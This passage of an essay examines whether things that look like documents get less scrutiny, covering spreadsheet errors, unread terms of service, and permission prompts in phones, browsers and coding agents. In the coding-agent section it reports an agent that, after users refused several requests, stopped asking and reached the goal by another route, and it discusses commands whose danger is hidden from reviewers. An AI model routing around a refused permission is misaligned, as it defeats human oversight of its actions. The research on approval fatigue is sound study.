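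Whichever explanation is right, the experiment measured only confidence. Confident people may stop looking for errors sooner, as Panko argues, but a confidence rating doesn't show how long anyone looked or what they missed. A stronger experiment would plant the same errors in a plain sheet and a polished one, then count the errors found and the false alarms. All four sheets were also tables, so the study provides evidence that presentation affects trust within one type of file, but not that people trust a table more than the same calculation written as program code. Neat formatting might increase trust in code too.

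The closest follow-up appears to be *Spreadsheet Guardian* (2016), which evaluated a tool rather than replicating the earlier study. The tool lets one person specify what results a spreadsheet should give, then warns others if their changes break those expectations. Participants tended to be overconfident about their work, and most liked how the spreadsheet looked. Citing Reithel and colleagues, the paper suggests that liking its appearance may have increased their "blindness to risks".

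But the researchers didn't vary the formatting, so they couldn't test the suggestion. They varied whether participants had the test rules, and those who had them were considerably less overconfident. Participants without the rules rated the spreadsheet as less maintainable but were still more confident that their version was correct, so people can apparently trust a spreadsheet even when they have a poor opinion of it.

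### The Reinhart and Rogoff growth spreadsheet

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*, which reported that average growth in 20 advanced economies after the Second World War was −0.1% a year when public debt exceeded 90% of gross domestic product (GDP). Politicians used the result to argue for cutting public spending. Robert Pollin, an economist at the University of Massachusetts, writes in LSE's *Public debt, GDP growth and austerity* that the US congressman Paul Ryan, the British chancellor George Osborne and the European commissioner Olli Rehn cited the paper.

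Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at Pollin's university, repeatedly failed to reproduce the figures. The World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013) recounts that Pollin at first assumed the student was wrong, because "these are eminent economists and he's a graduate student". At the start of April 2013, Reinhart and Rogoff sent Herndon their working spreadsheet. By April 15 he had a paper out with Pollin and their colleague Michael Ash.

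Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?*, calculated that average growth in the high-debt group was 2.2%, not −0.1%. They identified three main causes of the difference.

The first was the same mistake as in the clinic table. A formula that should have averaged 20 rows stopped after 15 and left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Herndon and colleagues attribute about 0.3 percentage points of the 2.3-point gap to this error.

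The other two causes were choices about data and method. Reinhart and Rogoff left out some available postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. They also averaged each country's growth, then gave every country equal weight, however many years it spent above the 90% line. A single year in New Zealand, when the economy shrank by 7.6%, therefore counted as much as 19 years of British growth averaging 2.4%. The missing years made this worse, because New Zealand had grown in most of them. The effects of the three causes depend on one another, so they can't be added up, but the formula error accounts for a fairly small part of the gap.

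Popular accounts often overstate the formula's role. The World Economic Forum, for instance, states in its guide that a basic Excel error led to the −0.1% figure. Herndon and colleagues listed coding errors first in the abstract of their working paper, but they put the exclusion of data first in the journal version.

Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error in April 2013 but didn't think it changed their central message. They denied excluding data selectively, explaining that they had still been assembling the data for those countries, and defended equal weighting as a way to stop a few countries with long periods of high debt from dominating the average. They also pointed out that the reanalysis still found growth about one percentage point slower in countries with debt above 90% than in those just below that level. Pollin (2014) later answered criticisms of the reanalysis in *Response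 to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication*.

Most people who relied on the result had never seen the spreadsheet, although the case is often told as a warning about trusting spreadsheets. They saw a published paper by two famous economists. Nobody could have found the short range by reading that paper more closely, but Herndon and his colleagues needed only about two weeks once they had the file. Pollin's first reaction suggests that the economists' reputation also kept people from questioning the figure. It is impossible to tell whether the look of a table made anyone less careful too, although it may have done so for Reinhart and Rogoff, who had the formulas in front of them.

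### Spreadsheets written with AI

Language models can now write formulas from a request in plain English. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025), which presents a benchmark for this kind of work, notes that earlier studies found inaccuracies in spreadsheet code that GPT models generated. *SODBench* (2025) uses models to document spreadsheet operations so that other people can understand and reproduce them, and reports promising results with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA-3.3. These three models are well behind those available in late 2026, so their results are a poor guide to how often a current model gets a formula wrong.

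Better models may make fewer mistakes, but they also change who checks the formulas. People who write a formula themselves have to think about its range at least once. If they instead ask a model for "the average wait", they can get a number without seeing the formula, which puts them in much the same position as any other reader of the finished table.

Written documentation could help such a person if it is specific enough. The description "This cell calculates the average wait at the clinics" would seem correct whether the formula covered four clinics or five. If the description were "This cell averages rows 1 to 4", the reader could notice that the formula leaves out Harbor, which is in row 5.

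## Terms of service: binding text that almost nobody reads

Unlike a spreadsheet formula, which a processor carries out, a contract clause depends on people: the company's staff, the customer and occasionally a judge. Researchers have recorded how many people open online terms, how long they spend on them, and whether they notice absurd clauses. One experiment also varied the length of an agreement and what people expected of it, which helps separate the reasons people don't read the terms.

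### What a click sets in motion

In the United States, people are generally bound by an online agreement once they show assent, for instance by clicking "I agree", even if they haven't read it. *Blind Consent?* (Plaut and Bartlett, 2011) lists possible consequences, such as losing the right to a refund or having to take disputes to private arbitration. The license for one antivirus program banned customers from publishing reviews without the maker's consent.

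Accepting terms of service is a lot like running a program, because a small action gives effect to text the person may never have read. The company can also carry out some clauses on its own. If the terms allow it to share customers' data, it can start without asking them again.

Terms of service stop resembling code when the two sides disagree, because a judge can refuse to enforce a clause for being unfair, which a processor cannot do with an instruction. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) explains that US courts at the time could strike out a clause as "unconscionable" if the buyer had no meaningful chance to agree to it and its content was shockingly one-sided. Some states also had laws against particular clauses, such as those that fix where a consumer must sue. Some judges, however, left such matters to the market. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*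 (1996), Judge Easterbrook enforced a software license's ban on commercial use, although the buyer argued that he could not have agreed to hidden terms. Plaut and Bartlett write that courts rarely invalidate clauses.

Clauses in terms of service need interpreting. If a company promises to share data only with "trusted partners", somebody has to decide who counts as one. A clause can also change what people do even if no court would uphold it, since a customer who believes a ban on reviews is binding may not write one.

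### How many people open the terms

Bakos and his colleagues used browsing records from January 2007, collected from households that had agreed to let a research company log every page they visited. The sample covered 45,091 households and 66 companies that offered software online. All of these companies published their license on their website, but none made buyers agree to it during checkout. In 120,545 visits to the companies that sold software, people opened a license 55 times, or about once every 2,200 visits.

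Many of those visitors may not have intended to buy anything. Among the 3,534 who began to check out at some point in the month, six (0.17%) had opened a license. Those who opened one rarely read it through. They spent a median of 29 seconds on the page, while a typical license would take 8 to 10 minutes to read. In the published version, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) reported on 48,154 monthly visitors and 90 companies, and again found that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the license.

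These figures show neglect, but they are weak evidence of how people respond to the look of a document, because nearly all the shoppers skipped the link and never saw the license. Showing people the text is a better test of what they do with it.

*The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2018) studied 543 students who believed they were joining a new social network called NameDrop. The students could agree to its privacy policy without opening it, and 74% did. Everyone then had to go through the terms of service, which would have taken about 16 minutes to read, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms allowed NameDrop to pass data to the US National Security Agency and to employers, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Of the students, 93% agreed to the terms and 98% missed these clauses.

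Agreeing to the terms is weak evidence that someone didn't read them, since a person who noticed the clause about the child could have taken it for a joke that no court would enforce. The reading times are stronger evidence. Half the students spent no more than 14 seconds on the terms, according to *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022). That paper repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 or over, and 83.4% accepted terms that demanded a kidney or another "redundant organ".

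Steinfeld (2016), in *I agree to the terms and conditions*, used eye tracking to compare two ways of presenting the same privacy policy. One group saw the policy with a checkbox below it, and the other saw only the checkbox and a link. Almost 80% of the 64 people in the link group ticked the box without opening the policy. Those who had the policy on the page looked at it for close to a minute, though reading all 451 words would have taken a little under two minutes.

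| Text and readers | Time for a full reading | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Software licenses, shoppers who opened one | 8 to 10 minutes | 48 seconds |
| NameDrop terms, students | About 16 minutes | 51 seconds |
| NameDrop terms, adults 50 and over | 16 to 27 minutes | 81 seconds |
| NameDrop privacy policy, adults 50 and over who opened it | 26 to 44 minutes | About 70 seconds |
| Steinfeld's policy, shown by default | Under 2 minutes | About 60 seconds |

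The average reading times are surprisingly close, considering that the longest text would take more than ten times as long to read as the shortest. People seem to spend about a minute on this kind of text and then move on. The samples differ too much to establish a rule, and a few slow readers pull the averages up. But if the pattern holds, people look at a short policy fairly seriously and only glance at a long one, even though they spend about the same time on each.

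More recent evidence is limited but similar. In *Disconsent forms*, a 2026 student project at the Irish college IADT, 114 participants spent only 47 seconds on the information sheet for a study, and less time on each successive page. They reported high concern about privacy, but this was unrelated to how long they read.

### What it would cost to read everything

A minute looks careless for one contract, but people face hundreds of them. McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated how long it would take an American to read the privacy policy of every website they visited in a year, once each. They measured the policies of 75 popular sites and found a median length of 2,514 words, or about 10 minutes at 250 words a minute. From audience figures for March 2008, they estimated that the average user visited 1,462 different sites a year. The calculation is then simple:

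1,462 policies × 10 minutes ≈ 244 hours a year

That is about 40 minutes a day, more than half the time people then spent online. The estimate ranges from 181 to 304 hours, depending on the length of the policies and the number of sites. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, which doesn't match its own table.) McDonald and Cranor value the lost time at $3,534 per person.

The number of sites is the weakest part of the estimate. Nobody had counted how many different sites people visit in a year, so McDonald and Cranor scaled up monthly figures. Many sites also collect nothing that a visitor cares about, and some share a policy with other sites. Even a tenth of the total would be about three working days a year, and it would cover only privacy policies. Obar (2024), in *Unpacking "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, measured the privacy policies and terms of service of 70 digital services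 together. Reading both would take an hour or more for 57 of the services. Those of the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS had 123,049 words, which would take 10.2 hours to read.

On these numbers, reading all the terms would be a poor use of almost anyone's time. It would be worth the effort only if people often found a clause that changed their decision and saved them from a substantial loss.

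### Can a few readers protect everyone else?

People who reasonably skip the terms may still be safe if enough others read them. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde made this argument, now known as the informed-minority hypothesis, in 1979. Some buyers compare terms and refuse to buy when the terms are bad. A seller who can't tell these buyers from the others has to offer everyone the same contract. If losing the readers would cost more than offering good terms, the seller offers good terms, and people who never read them benefit too. Scholars have often used the argument to oppose regulation of standard contracts.

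Whether it works depends on how many readers there are. Suppose a program sells for $50 and costs almost nothing to copy, and good terms would cost the seller an extra $10 a copy, mostly for a year of technical support. Non-readers buy it regardless, and readers buy it only with good terms. With 1,000 potential buyers, good terms bring in 1,000 × $40 = $40,000. Bad terms bring in $50 from each non-reader. The seller therefore prefers good terms only if at least 200 of the 1,000 are readers. In general, if *p* is the price, *k* the extra cost of good terms and *r* the share of readers, good terms pay when

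p − k ≥ (1 − r)p, or r ≥ k/p

Bakos and his colleagues reached the same 20% threshold with a fuller version of this model. They estimated the cost of good terms from the price of support contracts, typically 25% to 30% of the software's price, and lowered the estimate because prices overstate costs. The share of readers they observed was around 0.1%, about 200 times smaller than the threshold. If two in every 1,000 buyers read the terms, the seller in the example would keep the good terms only if they cost no more than 10 cents a copy.

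A few readers might be enough to make a seller offer a fairer clause if the clause costs little. Bakos and his colleagues concede that a fairer way of settling disputes might cost a seller as little as 0.1% of the price, though they doubt that sellers would respond to so few readers. The argument that a minority of readers can keep terms fair also assumes that those readers walk away from bad terms. Marotta-Wurgler checked this with browsing data in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* and found that people who read a license were equally likely to buy the product however one-sided the license was. If so, even a much larger minority of readers would put little pressure on sellers.

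Making the terms easier to find does not help much either. In *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, Marotta-Wurgler followed 47,399 households and found that more prominent disclosure made people only about 0.36% more likely to view a license. The software company PC Pitstop once offered a reward in its license to anyone who read that far. According to *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, four months passed before someone claimed the $1,000.

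None of this proves that the terms are bad. Bakos and his colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 647 software licenses in which almost all were harsher than the law's default rules, but not all were as harsh as the law allowed. Something evidently restrained sellers, perhaps concern for their reputation. A single reader can also protect others by publicizing a clause. When Facebook changed its terms so that it could keep using content that members had deleted, few people noticed until a consumer blog wrote about it. More than 38,000 users then joined a protest group. This protection doesn't require 20% of customers to read the terms, but it comes after people have already agreed, and it probably works better against a famous company than an obscure one.

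### What people think they have agreed to

Skipping the terms is sensible only if people know roughly what they are skipping. Plaut and Bartlett surveyed 182 students at an American university, about 80% of whom said they did not really read such agreements. Most (61%) said these agreements do not allow a company to collect and share information about them, although clauses allowing this are common. Students who used iTunes answered only two of six questions about its terms correctly, on average. Yet they tended to agree that the terms of online agreements were fair to them, with an average rating of 4.2 out of 6.

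People who assume that unread terms are fair will underestimate what reading them could save. But students who thought the terms were fair were no less likely to read them than other students, and very few gave fairness as their reason for not reading. Students who said they read the terms also did no better on the iTunes questions than those who said they didn't, so the way people actually read terms may not correct the mistake.

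The students were also unsure whether the terms would hold. Non-readers put the chance that a court would enforce an agreement against them at about 56%, and readers at 75%. *Consumer Perception of Legal Policies in Digital Technology* (Me2B Alliance, 2022) suggests that people are confused partly because many consumers don't regard terms of service as a contract. Participants in its focus groups knew that legal policies existed and that they ought to read them, but ignored them to get to the app sooner.

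This is perhaps the best support in these studies for the claim about appearance. Someone who mistakes a contract for a routine notice misjudges what it can do, and could well be less careful as a result. But the research doesn't show that people who recognize the terms as a contract read them more closely, and most people click past the link without seeing the text, so its appearance can't affect them.

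### Length, choice and sameness

When Plaut and Bartlett asked non-readers why they hadn't read the agreements, nearly a third mentioned length and about 30% said the agreements were all the same. Almost a fifth said they had no choice but to accept, and 19% said the terms were irrelevant to them. Such explanations can be rationalizations, so the researchers tested them in an experiment.

Researchers invited 257 students to try out a music website and analyzed the results of 240. Before the agreement appeared, each student saw one of six notes. One was a standard notice, and the other five each contradicted a common belief about such agreements. Half the versions then showed a long agreement, almost identical to the iTunes terms, in a small scrolling window. The other half showed a bulleted summary with a link to the full text. The site recorded how long each student spent on the agreement.

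| What the note told students about the long agreement | Extra reading time compared with the standard note |
|---|---|
| Its terms differed from those of other sites | 62 seconds |
| They could modify the terms | 24 seconds |
| It contained important, relevant information | 14 seconds |
| Most people read it | 8 seconds (not significant) |
| A reputable company offered it | 2 seconds (not significant) |

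The belief that all agreements are the same seems to matter most. A single sentence contradicting it added about a minute of reading time, as much as people spent on the whole text in most of the other studies. The results for choice and relevance are shakier, because they weaken or disappear when the analysis includes the 17 students the researchers excluded, mainly for guessing the study's purpose or giving false details. The last two rows show very little either way, since the notes apparently did not change what students believed.

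Choice also affected what students did after reading. Thirteen of the 240 declined the agreement, none of them in the group that could change it. Nine students in that group changed the terms, and five of the nine stopped the site from sharing their personal information, even though changes cost money. People who read a take-it-or-leave-it contract can't use what they learn to change its terms.

Shortening the agreement improved understanding the most. Students who saw the summary answered 69.3% of the questions about the terms correctly, compared with 57.2% for those who saw the long version and about 43% expected from guessing. They also accounted for ten of the thirteen refusals. Stating a short reading time can help too. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), a review for the British government, describes online experiments in which more people opened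 the terms when told that reading them "only takes five minutes".

AI models can now summarize almost any contract in seconds, which saves most of the reading time that McDonald and Cranor calculated. But people still have to ask for a summary, and most of the shoppers in the browsing data didn't even click a link to the terms. A summary can also leave out a clause that matters, and the user has still agreed to the full text. Plaut and Bartlett's students did better with a summary, but researchers had prepared it carefully, so their scores are probably closer to the best case.

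#### What is left for appearance to explain

The long agreement looked equally dense and legal whichever note came before it, so its appearance can't explain why some students read it for a minute longer than others. Steinfeld's two groups also had the same policy, but most of the link group didn't read it because they had to click to open it. Length, lack of choice and an extra step can explain much of the neglect, even if appearance plays no part.

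The summary is less informative on this point, because it was much shorter than the scrolling window and also looked much less like a contract, and either difference could have helped.

The way terms of service look may contribute to the belief that all agreements are the same. People recognize a box of legal prose at once and may assume that it contains the usual clauses. If so, they skip it because it looks familiar, and they might skip a page of program code just as quickly if they had seen a similar one every week for years.

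A better test would show two groups the same clauses, at the same length and with the same number of clicks. One group would see a paragraph of legal prose, and the other a list of settings already switched on, such as "Share my messages with employers". If far more people objected to the settings, the legal look would be a likely cause, provided the two versions were equally easy to understand.

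## Permission prompts: one-click approval on phones, in browsers and in coding agents

A permission prompt asks a person to allow or deny an action before it happens. Length explains much of why people neglect contracts, but it should matter far less here because most prompts take only a few seconds to read. In studies of prompts on phones, in web browsers and, most recently, in coding agents, people's responses varied widely. People heeded one browser warning more than nine times out of ten, while only about one tester in seven refused a dangerous command from a coding agent.

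### What a prompt shows in place of the code

A permission prompt is a short document that people see in place of code. In 2012, an Android phone displayed a phrase such as "Full Internet access" before it installed an app. The phone's owner could judge the phrase but couldn't see what the app would send over the internet.

Coding agents often show the actual command they want to run, but the command may only name another program. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) give the example of `python3 setup.py` in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. This command looks routine but runs whatever code setup.py contains, so someone could read the whole prompt and still not know what they were approving.

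Zhong and colleagues analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files or being open to such misuse. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information (a few reports belong to both groups). People who lose their files are more likely to post about it than people who catch a bad command, so the reports can't be used to estimate how often prompts work. But some harm did occur after users saw a prompt they had no way to judge.

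### Android permissions in 2012

For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and watched another 25 install apps on their own phones. At the time, the last page before installation listed the permissions an app requested, and the user had to accept all of them or cancel. In the survey, 17.5% reported looking at permissions the last time they installed an app. Of the 24 people the researchers watched whose attention they could assess, four looked at the permissions, ten didn't look but knew about them, and ten didn't know the page listed any.

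Reading the page would not have helped most people much. Of 302 respondents who answered three questions about what permissions allow, only eight got all three right. The large headings misled many of them. A permission to make phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as correctly said it allowed phone calls. Felt and colleagues suggest that people who overestimate what permissions allow may pay less attention to warnings, because they have little reason to read each one if every app seems to get dangerous powers.

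Repetition probably contributed too. About 90% of apps triggered a permission warning, and three participants volunteered that they used to look at permissions but had stopped. One woman had worried about apps that asked for her location, but gradually stopped worrying because so many did.

Still, five of the 25 participants sometimes paid attention to permissions and understood most of them. Five could describe a time they had canceled an installation because of permissions, but only two people were in both groups. Two of those who had canceled understood hardly any of the permissions they saw, so people can be cautious without understanding the risk.

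#### Mistaking permissions for legal terms

Two of the ten people who had never noticed the permissions knew they were accepting something on that page, but thought it was legal terms of use. They had never read it because legal text didn't interest them. For these two, the permissions got no scrutiny because they looked like a document. But this is only two people, and both mistook one kind of document for another.

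Böhme and Köpsell had already found a similar effect on a much larger scale in *Trained to accept?* (2010). They showed twelve variations of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog resembled a software license, the more likely people were to accept it. Polite requests, and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary, made people less likely to consent.

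This experiment supports the claim better than any of the research on macros, spreadsheets or contracts, because the researchers varied the presentation themselves and had a very large sample. However, acceptance measures scrutiny only indirectly. Böhme and Köpsell also offer a narrower explanation than the look of documents in general. Software licenses are everywhere, so people have presumably learned to click past them, and they automatically do the same with a dialog that resembles one. The cause would then be familiarity, as with terms of service.

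### Why people heeded some browser warnings

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded what people did when Firefox or Chrome warned them about a website. The data covered 25,405,944 warnings shown in the spring and early summer of 2013 to users who had agreed to share statistics with the browser makers. Some warnings were about malware (malicious software) and others about phishing (fake sites built to steal passwords). SSL warnings, named after the protocol for secure connections, appeared when the browser couldn't verify a site's identity.

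| Type of warning | Continued to the site in Firefox | Continued to the site in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people turned back at five of the six warnings. This contradicts the view, also raised in the Office macro debate, that users will click through any warning.

One likely reason is that these warnings filled the whole page and blocked the way to the site. Many earlier browser warnings were small symbols or messages in a toolbar, which people could overlook.

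Accuracy probably mattered as well. The list of malware and phishing sites that both browsers used had very few false alarms, so ignoring a warning based on it was almost always a mistake. But SSL warnings also appear when the owner of a harmless site has configured it badly. Someone who clicks through several of these without harm has good reason to take the next one less seriously.

#### The gap between Firefox and Chrome

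People continued past SSL warnings about twice as often in Chrome as in Firefox. Part of the gap arose because Firefox, by default, remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on each visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a person who leaves one suspicious site and visits a second one nine times. For the same behavior, that person clicks through one of two warnings in Firefox (50%) and nine of ten in Chrome (90%). The repeated warnings may also have made people pay less attention to them.

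Chrome also didn't let people bypass SSL warnings on some important sites, including Google and PayPal, so its figure leaves out warnings that people might have been especially likely to heed. This could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the two browsers. Firefox's warning showed a policeman and had the word "untrusted" in its title, which probably made some difference, but Akhawe and Felt doubt that appearance was the main cause.

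Extra clicks don't seem to have deterred people. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet people bypassed Chrome's more often. Most people may decide whether to continue when they first see the warning, and then click as many times as they have to.

#### How long people looked

Chrome also recorded how long people spent on its SSL warnings. Of those who continued to the site, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds for the same share of those who turned back. People clicked through the most common type of SSL error faster and more often than the others. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue, although people may have learned which errors tend to be harmless.

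People who click through a warning may still have paid attention to it. In Firefox's final dialog, people switched off the option to remember the exception permanently 21.3% of the time. They apparently wanted to see the site once but didn't trust it enough to give up future warnings.

People can also heed a warning without understanding it, as some of the Android users did. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) reports that later designs persuaded more people to turn back, but that earlier work suggested many still didn't understand the warnings.

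### How repetition wears down attention

Habituation to warnings is partly automatic. In *Users Aren't (Necessarily) Lazy*, Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2014) scanned people's brains as they looked at the same security warnings repeatedly. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply. It also dropped, but less, when people looked repeatedly at pictures of ordinary software. The researchers attribute habituation to how the brain works rather than to laziness or carelessness.

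*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tracked how attention to repeated warnings declined over a five-day working week. Fifteen people lay in a scanner for about half an hour each day and rated the severity of the warnings. Their eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to offset the decline. It fell less when the warnings changed in appearance, for instance by turning red or growing on the screen. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) had found the same advantage in brain scans and mouse movements.

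People who already know what a warning contains have less to look for, so looking at it less isn't necessarily a mistake. Vance and colleagues therefore also ran a three-week field experiment in which people installed apps on mobile devices and saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average. Participants heeded the warnings much less often as the weeks went by, but the decline was considerably smaller among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

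In this experiment, the warning's appearance clearly affected how closely people examined it, because the appearance was new. A red background attracts attention because the last warning was a different color, but it doesn't make the warning look less like a document.

People who have stopped looking at a prompt can also miss a change in its text. Vance and colleagues cite an online experiment in which people saw one dialog many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its contents changed. Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues suspect that inattention also spreads between dialogs that look alike. If so, someone who has dismissed hundreds of harmless notifications may barely look at a security warning they have never seen before. Their paper, *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*, proposes an experiment to measure this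 but has no results. The question is especially important for coding agents because they can ask for approval of dozens of harmless commands and one dangerous command in the same kind of box.

### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

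Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused the command, with a margin of sampling error of about two percentage points. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published the result to support replacing most of Claude Code's prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company therefore had an interest in showing that people miss a lot. The number could still be right, but this interest makes the gaps in the account matter more. The article calls the command "clearly dangerous" without quoting it, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was.

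It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. In everyday use, people reject about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers were similar, a 5% refusal rate late in a session is barely higher than their rate for prompts in general, and most of them had by then stopped distinguishing dangerous commands from routine ones.

#### What made the testers miss it

Habituation could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but it may not be the only cause. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Unless the vendor randomized when the command appeared, the later group may have contained more people who click quickly, because they get through more prompts. Tiredness could also have contributed to the fall.

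Habituation during the session also can't explain most of the misses, since about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. They may have brought the habit from previous work. Some may not have understood the command, like the many Android users who didn't understand permissions.

The testers also had little to lose. Approving a command that would wipe a folder is reasonable if the folder belongs to a study and nobody needs it. Earlier experiments on browser warnings had this problem too. Akhawe and Felt describe one in which 53% of all participants continued past a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In another, 46% of participants said they clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

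Programmers working on their own files would therefore probably catch more than 13.6% of such commands. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, and a real programmer may have a deadline. Even if programmers caught twice that share, they would still approve nearly three-quarters of clearly dangerous commands.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent did more than it should have.

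### How programmers handle prompts at work

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These rates are weak evidence of carelessness, because if 97% of commands are safe and useful, someone who examines every one will also approve 97%.

Many users of coding agents avoid permission prompts by making a quick choice that approves commands the agent hasn't written yet. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed every command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a Python program can do nearly anything the user can. A quarter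 of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 about how they decide whether to approve requests from coding agents. They then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but eventually "stopped caring" because the requests were all similar. Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

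About three-quarters (76.6%) said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than others, and 63.6% said they look harder at anything unexpected. Nearly everyone was more willing to let an agent read files than do other things. Checking selectively is a sensible way to handle a long series of mostly harmless requests, but it works only if the danger is visible in the prompt and people keep checking after dozens of prompts. Someone using this approach would notice a command that deletes a folder, but could easily approve `python3 setup.py`.

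The survey answers probably make people sound more careful than they are. In the Android survey, 56.7% of respondents claimed to have canceled an installation because of permissions, but only 20% of people interviewed in person could give details of doing so. Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and social media, and acknowledge that people with strong views on permissions may have been more likely to take part. They also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, described not reading anything.

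### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code can also present a written plan and ask the user to approve it. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Plans are longer than commands and look much more like documents, so a document-like appearance apparently does not always make people less critical.

Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people scrutinize plans more closely. That may be true, but rejection rates alone can't establish it. If users didn't want 39% of plans and 3% of commands, someone who read both with perfect care would reject them at the observed rates. Plans probably deserve rejection more often, because a plan can be safe and still solve the wrong problem, use a library the team dislikes or change more than the user wanted.

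Rejecting a plan lets a user redirect the agent before it has done any work. Refusing a single command may achieve much less, since the agent can look for another way to reach the same result. One person whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The researchers therefore recommend that tools let users distinguish between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. People have less reason to weigh each request when refusing a command changes little.

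Plans are also rarer than permission prompts, so people have less chance to get used to them. They come at a natural point for a decision, while a prompt interrupts work already underway. A programmer who can't follow a complicated shell command may easily understand a plan in plain English.

So the contrast doesn't show that looking like a document makes people more careful. But Claude Code's users often reject its plans, which counts against the idea that they approve almost every permission prompt because they defer to the agent. The tester experiment doesn't show whether they would notice a danger in a plan, because it put its dangerous command only in a permission prompt. A user who sends back a plan because it uses the wrong library might still approve a revised version that includes a step to delete the backups.

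## Changes released as content: CrowdStrike in 2024 and Grok in 2025

Organizations also often decide how closely to check a change based on its category. A software company may test every change to its program code for weeks but let staff publish new settings the same afternoon. A dangerous setting can then reach customers even if everyone follows the rules, because the rules don't require thorough testing for settings.

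Two companies have published accounts of failures caused by changes they made outside their ordinary code releases. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. In 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice had to explain how altered instructions made its chatbot Grok post offensive or bizarre replies.

### What CrowdStrike counted as code

CrowdStrike's product Falcon runs a program called a sensor on customers' computers to detect attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of update. Sensor Content comes with a new version of the sensor and includes program code. Rapid Response Content gives an existing sensor new patterns to look for. CrowdStrike describes it as configuration data and stresses that it "is not code or a kernel driver".

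The two kinds work together like a blank form and a completed one. Programmers write templates, which CrowdStrike (2024) calls "pre-made forms" in a glossary for general readers. Threat analysts fill in the fields, and the Content Validator program checks the result. On the customer's computer, the sensor's Content Interpreter reads the completed form and looks for matching activity.

| Before July 19, 2024 | Sensor code, including blank forms | Rapid Response Content (completed forms) |
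|---|---|---|
| Tests | Automated and manual tests, plus certification by Microsoft | An automatic check of each form, after one stress test of the template |
| Release | CrowdStrike's own computers, then early adopters, then everyone | All customers at once |
| Customer's choice | Could stay one or two versions behind | None |
| Frequency | Less often | 10 to 12 times a day |

Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, explained this difference at a congressional hearing, transcribed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025). He said the company had not treated content updates as code "because they were strictly configuration information".

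The distinction is reasonable up to a point. New code can do almost anything, while a completed form should only choose among things the sensor can already do. If the interpreter handles every possible form safely, the forms need little checking. CrowdStrike had some reason to be confident, because it had designed the interpreter to cope with faulty content.

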